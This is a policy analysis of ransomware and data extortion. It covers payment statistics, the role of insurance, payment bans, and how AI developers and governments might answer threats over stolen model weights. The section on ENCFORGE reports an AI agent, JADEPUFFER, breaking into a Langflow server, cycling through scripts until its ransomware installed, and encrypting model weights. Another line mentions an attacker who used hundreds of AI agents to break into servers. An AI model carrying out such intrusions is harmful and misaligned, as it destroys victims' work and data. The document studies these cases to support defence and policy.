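| Veeam | Coveware's clients, theft only | April–June 2026 | 15% |
| Veeam | Coveware's clients, all cases | April–June 2026 | 19% |
| GuidePoint | 29 negotiation clients | July–September 2026 | Just under 21% |
| Chainalysis | Worldwide estimate | 2025 | 28% |
| Sophos | Surveyed victims with locked files | 2025 to early 2026 | 48% |
| Proofpoint | Surveyed victims worldwide | Published July 2026 | 54% |

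The figures differ partly because Sophos counted only victims with locked files, who have more reason to pay. Coveware's clients also get advice from a firm that generally recommends not paying. But a company that hires a negotiator is often in serious trouble, which should make payment more likely. GuidePoint thinks its clients are unusual for this reason, and its 21% amounts to about six companies. Veeam warns that Coveware's cases are not a representative sample. All of these companies sell protection or help after an attack, so none is a neutral observer.

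Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, tracked about $820 million paid to ransomware gangs in 2025, compared with $892 million in 2024. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* explains that these totals grow as the company identifies more of the gangs' accounts. Its first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, which has since risen by almost 10%. If the 2025 figure rises by the same proportion, it will reach about $900 million, slightly more than the 2024 total.

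Chainalysis also estimates that the share of victims who paid fell from about 64% in 2024 to 28% in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Such a steep fall is hard to believe, because the average of Coveware's quarterly rates fell only from 30% to 24%. One possible cause is an inflated count of victims. Chainalysis' *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* warns that some gangs repost old victims or copy them from other gangs' sites. Each false listing looks like another victim who refused to pay.

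American banks report suspected ransom payments to the Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) puts the total at $1.1 billion in 2023 and $734 million in 2024. These figures include some attempted payments and omit any that banks did not notice. The fall followed police operations against two of the largest gangs, ALPHV and LockBit. Reported incidents fell by only 2%, but the average amount per incident dropped from about $730,000 to $500,000.

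Gangs often remove victims from their sites after being paid, so the lists grow when more victims refuse. If gangs attacked 1,000 companies every year and listed only those that refused, a fall in the share that pays from 50% to 25% would lengthen the list from 500 companies to 750. Gangs listed 75% more victims in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but because refusals have become more common since 2019, this increase isn't strong evidence that refusing to pay fails to deter attacks.

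Attacks have probably also become more common, because they have become cheaper. The average price of stolen access to a company's network fell from about $1,400 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to figures in The Record. At that price, a gang with no other expenses that received $400,000 from each paying victim would break even if one victim in 900 paid. Real attacks cost more, but AI is reducing the labour they need. GuidePoint's report describes one attacker who used hundreds of AI agents to break into print servers at 395 organisations.

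### Whether insured victims pay more

Some ransomware gangs search stolen files for the victim's insurance policy. LockBit let partners use its software in return for a share of the ransom. *Inside LockBit* (2025) describes negotiations in which these partners mentioned a victim's bank balance or pointed out that insurance would cover the cost. Tom Meurs, a Dutch police officer, found similar behaviour in his doctoral research, according to TechRadar's *Ransomware operators are demanding more if they detect cyber-insurance*.

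In the Dutch data, 44% of insured victims paid, compared with 24% of uninsured ones. The average payment was €708,105 for insured victims, more than five times the €133,016 for uninsured ones. This doesn't show that insurance caused the differences, because rich companies are more likely to buy insurance and gangs demand more from them whether or not they are insured.

Meurs and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with a statistical model of 382 attacks, which estimates first whether a victim pays and then how much. Among victims with similar revenue, backups and other characteristics, insurance had no detectable effect on whether they paid, but insured victims who did pay gave about 2.7 times as much as uninsured ones. Stealing data as well as locking it increased the ransom paid by a factor of about 4.4 but had no clear effect on whether victims paid.

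Differences in revenue are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Meurs and colleagues estimate that a 1% increase in revenue raises the ransom by 0.12%, so a company with ten times the revenue would pay only about a third more. However, the revenue figures came from public business databases that may be inaccurate, and revenue is a poor measure of what a company has to lose. A clinic and a builder's merchant can have the same revenue, but the clinic's records are far more sensitive. If companies with sensitive records are also more likely to buy insurance, the estimated effect of insurance will include some of the effect of the records.

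The finding that insurance doesn't make payment more likely has another weakness. The model controls for whether victims used the recovery firm, so it hides any effect insurance has by bringing in professionals who can arrange payment. Insurers often help customers hire such firms, and this firm's clients paid in 52% of cases, compared with 21% of victims known only to the police. The firm may not have caused that difference, though, because victims in the worst trouble may also be the most likely to seek help.

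*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (2025), by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, examined 481 attacks and again found no evidence that insurance made victims more likely to pay. But attackers gave insured victims smaller discounts, which fits the idea that gangs hold out for more when they know an insurer will pay. The study doesn't independently confirm the earlier work, because its data came from the same police and company files.

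The same study includes 237 negotiations that had become public. Nobody who exchanged ten or fewer messages with a gang got a discount, whereas 86% of those who exchanged more than 100 did, usually a large one. Patience may lower ransoms, as it does in kidnappings, but the longest conversations probably involved the victims most willing to make a deal, since a victim who never intended to pay has little reason to write 100 messages.

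Specialists also disagree about whether insured victims are more likely to pay. The 65 people interviewed for *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision* (Cartwright, Cartwright and MacColl, 2023), who work on insurance, security or ransomware, were divided on the question. The study suggests both sides can be right, depending on how badly the attack disrupts the business and whether the thieves took sensitive data. Insurance makes it easier to refuse when it covers recovery and easier to pay when it reimburses the ransom.

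Insurance itself probably raises the ransoms of those who pay, because gangs mention policies during negotiations and insured victims pay more than uninsured ones even after accounting for revenue. The evidence that insurance makes victims more likely to pay is weak. A company can reduce the risk of gangs finding its policy by keeping it off the network they would search. This would help a small AI company more than a frontier developer, whose wealth is already public.

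### What victims get for their money

Victims who pay for a key usually get one that works. Of the 119 paying victims in the second Dutch study, three never received a key and eight received one that was late, incomplete or faulty at first. The other 108, or 91%, apparently received a working key without these problems, although some failures may have gone unrecorded.

Nine of the 119 faced new demands after paying. One company paid €10,000, and the attackers then said that this was the price for a single server and that the full price was about €1.3 million. The company refused and spent at least €2.5 million on recovery. Companies in this position rarely had working backups, so they had little power to resist.

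None of the nine new demands concerned stolen data that the gang had failed to delete. This is weak evidence that gangs delete the data, because the attacks took place before 2023 and a victim can't see what remains on a gang's computers. According to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), many advisers used to recommend paying LockBit because it seemed to have a strong financial reason to keep its promises and paying victims' data rarely appeared online. That advice proved wrong in February 2024, when police found that LockBit still held data from victims who had paid.

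That same month, ALPHV attacked Change Healthcare, which processes payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. Its owner, UnitedHealth, paid $22 million in bitcoin. ALPHV's leaders then kept the whole ransom and shut the gang down. The partner who had carried out the attack complained of being cheated and claimed to still have the data. In April another gang, RansomHub, demanded a second payment and posted samples of the stolen data. The theft affected about 190 million people.

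ALPHV's leaders, like Lapsus$ when it disbanded, no longer had a reputation to protect. Police had disrupted the gang two months earlier, which may have persuaded its leaders to take the money and leave. Police operations can therefore make paying a gang riskier, even if they reduce the number of attacks.

PowerSchool, an American company that makes student-records software for schools, paid a ransom after a data theft in December 2024. It received a video that supposedly showed the thief deleting the data. In May 2025 somebody used data from the same theft to extort school districts in Canada and North Carolina. A 19-year-old American student later pleaded guilty to the original attack. The payment may have delayed the new demands, but it did not prevent them.

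Leaks and hacks can also expose what a gang promised to keep secret. Silent Ransom Group stole files from American law firms, some of which paid to keep the thefts secret. In 2026 the gang's internal chats leaked and named several victims that had paid, according to Coveware. Icarus, which stole Klue's data, was apparently hacked itself, which may be how other criminals got the data.

Instructure's agreement with ShinyHunters in May 2026 resembles PowerSchool's, except that the evidence of deletion was logs rather than a video. PowerSchool's payment was followed by new demands about four months later, so a few months without new demands on Instructure wouldn't show that ShinyHunters had deleted the data. After the attack on Instructure, GuidePoint recorded attacks on six more education technology companies by six different groups. News of the agreement may have attracted some of them, but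 attacks were rising in general.

In Proofpoint's survey, 22% of the British organisations that paid faced further extortion. SC Media gives no comparable figure for those that refused, and gangs sometimes return to them too, so the 22% doesn't show that paying increased the risk. To measure the effect of paying, researchers would have to spend years following similar victims that did and didn't pay, including some whose data had not yet been published.

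A victim who pays to keep stolen data secret should assume that the payment can buy only a delay. A few months of secrecy may be worth something to a company that is about to publish the material anyway, or to an AI developer whose stolen model will soon be out of date, but they are worth much less to a patient whose medical history will be just as sensitive in ten years.

### Bans on payment and duties to report

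Some governments have tried to reduce ransom payments by law. Most of these laws let private companies pay, although sanctions law can forbid payments to particular gangs.

| Place | Who is covered | Rule | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | State agencies, local governments and public schools | They may not pay attackers or communicate with them | 2021 |
| Florida | State agencies, counties and municipalities | They may not pay, and must report an attack within 12 hours | 2022 |
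| Australia | Businesses with annual revenue above A$3 million, and critical infrastructure | They must report a payment within 72 hours | 2024, in force since May 2025 |
| Britain | Public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure | They would not be allowed to pay | Proposed in 2025 |

Nobody seems to have reliably measured whether the two American bans reduced attacks. A ban in one state would reduce a gang's income only slightly. Suppose public bodies in that state make up 2% of a gang's victims, and they pay as often and as much as the others. If the ban stops all of them from paying, the gang loses 2% of its income. It may not notice the loss, and its members may not know about the law.

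In 2024 the RansomHub gang stole data from Florida's Department of Health, which could not legally pay a ransom, and published the data after the state did not pay. This one case isn't enough to tell how many other gangs stayed away. In the Sophos survey, 72% of state and local government organisations paid, more than in any other sector, so a ban that worked could greatly reduce what gangs earn from them. But that figure covers 17 countries, and the rates in North Carolina and Florida may be different.

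North Carolina's law barred the state's schools from paying a ransom but not their private supplier, PowerSchool, which paid. The schools then received demands anyway. The law had cut off only one source of money, as had the Argentine government when it refused to pay kidnappers while companies paid.

Australia's law is more useful for collecting information than for preventing payments. Businesses must report ransom payments, which should eventually give researchers better totals than leak sites or surveys do. To calculate a payment rate, researchers would also need to know how many victims refused to pay. The reporting duty might also make companies less willing to pay, but it is too new for any fall in payments to be good evidence of that.

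The British government announced in July 2025 that it intended to go ahead with its ban. Under the proposals, private companies outside the ban would have to tell the authorities before paying, and victims would have to report attacks whether they paid or not. Those reports would make it possible to calculate the share of victims who pay, which Australia's law does not. The proposals needed new legislation, so they cannot explain the low payment rates of 2025.

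A British ban might affect AI developers indirectly. Britain has counted data centres as critical infrastructure since 2024, so the ban could cover a company that hosts a model without covering the developer that owns it. An extortionist who had locked the data centre's systems could send the demand to the developer instead. To prevent this, the law would have to forbid one company to pay on another's behalf.

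### ENCFORGE and the only copy of a model

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described ENCFORGE, the ransomware that an AI agent called JADEPUFFER used to attack AI models. ENCFORGE targets about 180 file types, including weights and training data, according to Mascellino (2026), in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*. In an earlier campaign, JADEPUFFER carried out what researchers called the first ransomware attack run from start to finish by a language model.

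JADEPUFFER got in through the same server it had attacked before, which ran Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It used a flaw that American authorities had listed more than a year earlier as actively exploited. When its first attempt to install the ransomware failed, it tried six scripts in under five and a half minutes until one worked. ENCFORGE then encrypted every version of the models on the shared storage in a single pass.

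Sysdig found nothing in ENCFORGE that would copy data out, and JADEPUFFER has no leak site, so the attack threatened only the victim's access to its files. Backups should protect against that, but a model in training changes every day, and the last clean copy may be weeks or months old. Sysdig estimates that repeating the lost work would cost between $75,000 and $500,000 per model. If the training data was on the same machine, the developer would have to rebuild it first.

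It is unclear whether paying would get a victim's files back. Recovery may be technically possible, because ENCFORGE contains an address for contacting the extortionist and encrypts files in a way that normally lets whoever holds a second, secret key unlock them. However, Mascellino describes the program as built to destroy models and does not mention any victim who paid or recovered a file. The 91% success rate in the Dutch data came mostly from other gangs, some of which had a reputation to protect.

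A victim could ask for proof that the key works, but the usual test would be less convincing for a model. In one negotiation that Meurs and colleagues quote, the gang offered to unlock two or three files of up to 10 megabytes each. A large model's weights take up many gigabytes, so a key that opens a small document might still fail on them. Some keys in the Dutch cases worked only on certain types of file. The victim should ask the attacker to unlock a large piece of a model, then compare it with an older copy or check that it still runs.

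Suppose the lost work would cost $500,000 to repeat, and the victim sees a 50% chance of getting a working key. If we ignore delays and the risk of encouraging later attacks, the victim should pay no more than $250,000. With a backup from the day before, the loss might be only $10,000, and the limit would fall to $5,000.

A developer that keeps its only copy of a model online, or several copies on the same storage, could lose the model in one attack. It needs at least one recent copy that an intruder on its network can't change or delete, and it should store the training data and code separately. It should also practise restoring the model, since failed backups left many of the Dutch victims willing to pay.

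If a frontier developer keeps a backup of its model weights, a thief could steal the backup and threaten to publish it. The developer can reduce that risk by encrypting the backup and storing the key elsewhere. It must then protect the key from loss as carefully as the weights, because it can't restore the model from the backup without the key.

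## What developers and governments can settle before a demand arrives

A developer that receives a demand may have only days to answer it. It can decide beforehand whether it would pay, who may approve a payment, who talks to the extortionist, and when to tell the police and its customers. No frontier developer appears to have published a policy on these points. The large developers' safety frameworks describe how they protect weights from theft, but not how they would respond to extortion. California and New York require such frameworks but, as Delaney and colleagues point out, set no minimum standard for them, so a developer can comply without mentioning extortion. Some developers may have confidential plans, which can speed up a response but can't deter an extortionist who doesn't know about them.

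### Coinbase and Checkout.com

In May 2025 Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, announced that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support staff to copy customer records and had demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction. The records covered almost 70,000 people and included addresses and images of identity documents. Criminals could use them to pose as Coinbase staff and trick customers into sending money, so the company promised to reimburse customers who had already done so.

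Coinbase estimated that the incident would cost it $180 million to $400 million, at least nine times the ransom. Refusing could still have been the right choice, because the criminals already had the records and could have kept using them after being paid.

The reward gives accomplices a reason to betray each other. If five people planned to split a $20 million ransom equally, each could get at most $4 million, but one who informed on the others might get the whole reward. The company pays only if the offer works. But it might refuse to reward someone who took part in the theft, and large rewards attract false tips. In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced that police in the Indian city of Hyderabad had arrested a former support agent. He thanked the police and did not mention the reward.

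Checkout.com, which processes card payments for online shops, refused a ransom demand from ShinyHunters in November 2025. The thieves had got into an old file-storage system that the company had failed to shut down properly. According to TechRadar's *Hacked company CTO refuses to pay ransom demand*, the files dated from 2020 and earlier and affected fewer than a quarter of Checkout.com's current customers, and the thieves did not reach card numbers or customers' money. The company apologised and promised to give the ransom amount, which it did not specify, to Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Oxford for research on cybercrime.

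A donation of this kind costs the company as much as paying the extortionist would, which suggests that it didn't refuse because of the price. The next extortionist therefore has less reason to hope that a smaller demand will succeed. But the donation does nothing to catch the thieves, and the company's directors could still pay next time.

Both companies announced their refusal after a theft, when they already knew what the thieves had, and neither faced a threat to the public. A frontier developer that announced a refusal in advance would be making a bigger commitment, because it would not know what it might have to give up by refusing.

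### What makes a refusal believable

Announcing a refusal to pay won't deter an extortionist who expects the directors to change their minds. In the earlier example of stolen weights, paying would prevent an expected loss of $40 million and cost the company itself only $5 million through later attacks. The directors would therefore still gain from paying any ransom below $35 million.

A commitment has to make payment more expensive. If breaking the promise would cost the company K, its directors gain from paying only when

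R < (d₀ − d₁)·L − F − K

where R is the ransom, (d₀ − d₁)·L is the expected loss that payment prevents, and F is the company's own cost from encouraging later attacks. If K is $20 million, the highest ransom worth paying falls to $15 million. If K is more than $35 million, no ransom is worth paying. So even a penalty too small to prevent payment lowers what an extortionist can hope to collect.

| Commitment | What paying would cost the developer | Who could lift it | Main weakness |
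|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Embarrassment and lost trust | The developer's own directors | A secret payment may cost nothing extra |
| Contract with customers | Damages or lost business | The customers | Customers may want the developer to pay |
| Insurance exclusion | The full ransom, with no reimbursement | The insurer, for a higher premium | A rich developer can pay anyway |
| Law | Fines or prosecution | The legislature, or prosecutors who look away | Hard to enforce when lives are at risk |

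A public pledge not to pay is the easiest of these measures to adopt and the easiest for an extortionist to find. It also helps directors resist pressure from customers who want a quick settlement. But it can be broken with little consequence, particularly in secret. In 2023 dozens of governments in the International Counter Ransomware Initiative declared that their own institutions should not pay ransoms, but the declaration sets no penalty for a government that does.

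A developer that keeps its promise not to pay may still have trouble convincing others that it did. In the foreword to Jenkins's paper, Parachini writes that when governments rescued hostages, terrorists elsewhere chose to believe the rescue was a cover for a payment. Similarly, if an extortion group releases nothing after its deadline, others could conclude that the developer paid. A developer could ask an outside auditor to confirm every year that it had paid no ransom, which would make a secret payment riskier for its directors.

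A contract can raise K much further. If a developer promised to pay $1 million to each of 50 partner companies if it ever paid a ransom, paying one would cost it an extra $50 million, enough to rule out every ransom in the example. However, American and English courts may refuse to enforce an agreed sum far larger than the partners' real loss. The partners might also release the developer from its promise if the thief had their data too. Release would be harder to get if the contract required all 50 partners to agree, rather than a majority.

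Excluding ransoms from an insurance policy makes the developer bear the cost of paying one, without penalizing payment. Under a policy that covers ransoms with a $1 million deductible, a company would pay only $1 million of a $15 million ransom. In 2021 the insurer AXA stopped writing new policies in France that reimbursed ransoms. Insurance seems to raise the ransoms of victims who pay, so a developer could buy cover for repairs, legal costs and customers' losses but not for ransoms. The exclusion would matter more to a supplier the size of Mercor than to a company with billions in cash. A small supplier also has the best argument for keeping ransom cover, since a ransom it can't afford may put it out of business.

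Governments can also set conditions on insurance coverage for ransoms without excluding them entirely. Since 2023 French law has let insurers pay for losses from a cyberattack, including a ransom, only if the victim files a complaint with the authorities within 72 hours of learning of the attack. This gives the police a chance to trace the money, though it doesn't stop anyone from paying.

A law against paying extortionists can apply to every developer in a country, so no company has to worry that its competitors will pay while it refuses. It can also threaten directors with prison, a penalty the company can't take on for them. But a ban gives victims who intend to pay a reason to hide the crime, as some families of kidnapping victims in Italy did when courts could freeze their assets.

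None of the three private commitments is likely to hold against a threat to the public. Directors who expected payment to prevent $4 billion of harm, as in the earlier example, would break a $50 million contract, and many people would think they were right. A developer could therefore limit its pledge to demands over trade secrets, customer records and hijacked agents, and promise to refer any threat to the public to the government. Extortionists would then have a reason to describe every theft as a public danger. To prevent that, the developer could decide in advance which of its models are dangerous enough for their theft to count as a threat to the public, such as those it has withheld from general release.

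### Who decides and who talks

One executive can decide how to answer a demand faster than a board can, but may also have more reason to conceal the incident. In 2016 hackers stole records on 57 million Uber customers and drivers. Uber's chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay them $100,000 through a programme meant to reward people who report security flaws, and had them sign confidentiality agreements. Federal regulators were already investigating Uber over an earlier breach. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing that investigation and concealing a crime.

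A small committee of directors who don't run the security department would take somewhat longer to decide but would have less reason to conceal the incident. It needs its own legal adviser, and deputies because extortionists often strike on holidays. An engineer on duty should be able to order the shutdown of a hijacked agent without waiting for the committee or anyone else, since each hour of delay cost $800,000 in the example of the 400 shops.

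The person who talks to the extortionist should not be the one who can approve a payment. A negotiator who has to consult a committee can delay without appearing to refuse, and can't give in to a threat during the conversation. A developer has to reply if it wants to ask for proof of possession, but any reply shows the extortionist that somebody is reading, which is an argument for the complete silence that North Carolina requires of its public bodies.

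A professional negotiator has experience that a developer's own staff lack, but hiring one without checks is risky. In December 2025 two men who had worked for companies that help ransomware victims, one of them as a negotiator, pleaded guilty in the United States to taking part in ALPHV attacks. A developer that chooses a firm in advance has time to vet its staff and ask how it charges, since a firm that takes a percentage of the ransom earns more when the ransom is higher.

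Everyone outside the committee, except the negotiator, needs to know not to answer the extortionists. Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters offered followers money to email executives, and an executive's irritated reply could reveal information or contradict the negotiator. The committee should also have a way to communicate outside the company's systems, which the intruder may be reading.

Customers who hear about an attack early can change their passwords or take work back from an agent. But a warning about a false claim frightens them for nothing, and a warning about a real one alerts an attacker who still has access that time is short. If agents have been hijacked, the developer can avoid most of this problem by revoking access first and sending the warning minutes later. If stolen weights could be used to attack software, the developer should first warn the makers of that software privately, because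 a public list of the flaws would also help other criminals. A developer can write these messages in advance and fill in the details when a demand arrives.

### FBI advice and sanctions

The FBI advises ransomware victims not to pay, because payment doesn't guarantee the return of data and encourages further attacks. This advice isn't legally binding. The bureau has acknowledged that executives will consider every option when a business can't function, and it asks victims to report an attack whether or not they pay.

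Calling the police early can help a developer recover a ransom. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, paid a ransomware gang 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. The company had told the FBI, and a month later the government recovered 63.7 of the bitcoin. The police can also help a developer recognise a hoax by comparing the demand with others they have seen.

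Companies hesitate to call the police because investigators may care more about catching the gang than about the company's deadline, and because what the company tells them could come out in court. Extortionists also often forbid it, though they usually can't tell whether a victim has obeyed unless they are reading its email. A developer that already knows an FBI agent can phone that agent within an hour.

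American sanctions law is stricter than the FBI's advice, forbidding payments to people and groups on the Treasury's sanctions lists and to countries under a general embargo, such as North Korea. The Treasury's *Updated Advisory on Potential Sanctions Risks for Facilitating Ransomware Payments* (2021) warns that victims, and the insurers, negotiators and banks that help them pay, can be liable even if they did not know who would receive the money.

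The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the payment, or a fixed sum of several hundred thousand dollars if that is higher. A developer that paid a $25 million ransom to a sanctioned gang could therefore owe up to $50 million more. If its directors thought there was a 30% chance both that the thief was under sanctions and that the Treasury would impose the full penalty, the expected penalty would be $15 million. Sanctions therefore partly commit developers to refusing, and the thief can do little about it, because they would have to reveal their identity to prove that they were not under sanctions.

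No ransomware victim appears to have been publicly fined for such a payment, so directors may consider the risk small. The Treasury is more lenient with victims that report the attack promptly and fully to the police and cooperate, which is another reason to call the police before paying. A victim can also apply for a licence to pay, but the Treasury decides each application separately, with a presumption of refusal.

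### When a developer must report stolen weights

California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on reporting frontier AI incidents by October 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three laws cover the theft of weights only when somebody has been hurt.

The Californian law, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its text, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts the theft of such a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both deadlines apply only to events that meet the definition, so the law, read literally, would not require the developer in the example of the $25 million demand to report anything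 while the thief was waiting for an answer.

| Rules | Is theft of the weights enough? | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No, somebody must be hurt | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, somebody must be hurt | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | In force from 1 January 2027 |
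| Illinois | No, somebody must be hurt | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Five days | Voluntary, but supports a binding duty |

The laws also cover incidents in which a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, materializes because of certain actions by the model. A cyberattack counts only if the model carried it out without meaningful human oversight, so a gang that closely directed a stolen model to attack banks might fall outside this definition, however much damage it did.

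The condition about death or injury entered California's bill through late amendments, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. New York's legislature at first passed a broader rule. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the 2025 bill covered a theft of weights if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. In March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that brought the act into line with California's law. The amended act sets fines of $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones (DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

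Illinois followed the same pattern, judging by a late version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note that Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring an annual independent audit from 2028. The audit applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Large developers must also describe how they protect unreleased weights, so an auditor might find weak protection before anyone steals the weights.

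A narrow definition spares agencies from reports about minor incidents, such as an employee opening the wrong folder, but the government may then learn of a theft only when it can no longer prevent the harm. The legislatures could fix most of this problem by dropping the condition about death or injury when someone has copied the weights, and keeping it when someone has only accessed them. Developers would not have to fear immediate publicity, because California and Illinois exempt these reports from their public records laws.

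European rules are better suited to extortion. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, after it learns that its model was involved. Theft includes unauthorised access to weights in secure storage, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The first report must describe the developer's actual or planned response, so a developer with a ten-day ransom deadline would have to tell the European Commission's AI Office by the halfway point whether it planned to pay. Further reports follow at least every four weeks, and a final one is due within 60 days of the end of the incident.

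The code binds only the companies that sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused. But act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", whether or not they have signed. The Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may reassure lawyers who would rather wait to report. The Commission's powers to enforce these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

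A developer that wanted to stay silent could still argue that a theft without visible harm is not yet a serious incident. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death or serious damage to property, and the code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. The argument looks weak because the code explicitly names the theft of weights, but no court has ruled on it.

Companies listed in the United States have a separate duty to tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important enough to affect an investor's judgment. The theft of a leading model's weights would probably qualify. Coinbase disclosed its case under this rule, which does not apply to developers without listed shares.

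Congress may override the American state laws. In June 2026 two House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override them and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). If Congress replaced the state laws, it could require developers nationwide to report stolen weights even before anyone is hurt.

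### A response cell for stolen weights

The United States reorganised its handling of hostage cases in June 2015, after families of Americans killed in Syria complained that agencies had contradicted each other and threatened the families with prosecution. President Obama created two groups and a special envoy post. The Hostage Recovery Fusion Cell, based at the FBI, brings together staff from the FBI, the State Department, the Treasury, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, and includes an official who keeps families informed. The Hostage Response Group at the White House advises the president on policy and individual cases. The special envoy, at the State Department, deals with foreign governments. The no-concessions policy stayed in place, but Obama's directive clarified that officials could still talk to hostage-takers.

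A similar cell for stolen weights would give a developer one office to call instead of six. The FBI could investigate the thief while the Treasury checked for sanctions and government scientists tested what the model could do. Another team could warn software companies and hospitals. The developer would have the role that the family has in a hostage case, though officials would have more reason to doubt its account.

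The cell would also have much less to do. Kidnappers take Americans every year, but nobody has confirmed a theft of frontier weights. A permanent staff would soon find other work, so it would make more sense to train people in existing agencies and call them together for drills and real cases.

Wasil and colleagues divided the government's task in such a theft into detecting the threat, passing the information to the right people, and responding. They thought the second step could easily fail, because a junior official might receive a credible warning and not know whom to tell, or a senior official might dismiss it for lack of technical knowledge. Their proposals included written plans with simple flowcharts, a list of contacts at AI companies and cloud providers, agreed signs that would trigger each plan, and regular drills to test the plans. They also suggested an office for AI emergencies,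 modelled on the White House office for pandemics.

The study relied partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a source of warning for the government. The order required developers to tell the government about powerful models and how those models were protected, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

In their scenario, a foreign state steals a model for its own use with an insider's help, and they recommend putting most of the government's effort into prevention. Extortion is slightly more hopeful, because a thief who makes a demand reveals the theft before releasing the model. Ten days is enough to send warnings and repair some of the most dangerous flaws if somebody has already decided who does what. Unlike a plan for espionage, a plan for responding to extortion would need a person who can judge the proof of possession and a person who can decide about payment.

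A thief may be in a country that does not cooperate with American police. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments could use such a channel to warn each other that criminals were about to release a stolen model, which would put hospitals and banks in both countries at risk. It is unclear whether the channel covers thefts by criminals. American officials might also hesitate to use it, because China, a rival, would learn from the warning that a copy was for sale. The two governments could at least agree in advance on the minimum a first warning must contain.

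### Three rules for a threat to the public

In the 1970s, RAND researchers compared three hostage policies, which were strictly refusing concessions, responding flexibly, and putting the hostages' safe release first. A government preparing for threats to release a dangerous model has a similar choice. It can ban payment without exceptions, ban it but allow waivers, or let the developer decide.

A ban on ransom payments with no exceptions is the easiest rule to explain to an extortionist. A gang that believes the ban will hold, and has no other use for the weights, has no reason to steal them. The ban also prevents officials from paying in a panic. But it could lead to many deaths if a modest payment would have given hospitals three months to repair their software. Defenders can answer that the payer gets only a promise, and that in the earlier example warnings and repairs prevented more harm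 than the ransom did.

That answer isn't quite enough, because a government could do the protective work and also let the developer pay. The ban is also hard to believe in, because the legislature could suspend it within a day and prosecutors could decline to charge directors who had saved lives. The larger the threatened disaster, the more likely an extortionist is to expect this. The government might then make an exception to a supposedly absolute ban anyway, in a hurry and without any procedure for checking the thief's claim.

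Leaving the choice to the developer allows a fast decision, because the developer knows the model best and needs nobody's permission. But it would bear only 1% of the loss in the example, so its interests may differ from the public's. Supporters of free choice could reply that courts can make the developer compensate the victims, so that it takes their losses into account. Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must consider the public interest as well as their shareholders'.

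Lawsuits over a release could take a decade, though, and many victims would never learn which model the attackers had used. A director with ten days to decide would reasonably give such claims little weight. The duty to consider the public interest leaves directors wide discretion, and outsiders can rarely enforce it. Letting developers decide for themselves how to respond therefore works better when a demand threatens trade secrets than when it threatens the public.

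A ban on payment, with waivers, leaves the decision to people who can consider all the victims. Sanctions law already works this way for some gangs, since the Treasury forbids paying them but can grant a licence. Before granting a waiver for a dangerous model, the government could require that the thief has passed a proper test of possession, that independent scientists have confirmed the danger, and that a delay would let defenders prevent serious harm. One named official would have to sign the waiver.

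Extortionists would learn to tailor their crimes to qualify for the waiver. They would steal only the most dangerous models and describe the consequences as vividly as possible, and each waiver would weaken the ban for the next case. Jenkins lists earlier prisoner exchanges and the arms sales to Iran among the things that made the American policy on hostages seem less clear. A government can't eliminate this problem, but it can keep the expected reward low. The gang in the earlier example, which spent $1 million on each attempt and succeeded once in five, would profit only if more than one in five of its $25 million demands led to a waiver.

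The law could also cap the ransom. With a cap of $4 million, this gang would lose money even if the government granted every waiver, because each successful theft costs it $5 million on average. A thief might reject $4 million and insist on $25 million, and officials would then be tempted to exceed the cap. But a thief who has no buyer for the weights gains more from accepting $4 million than from publishing them for nothing, so officials would find the cap easier to stick to than a complete refusal to pay. The cap would be much less effective against a thief who could sell the weights to a state.

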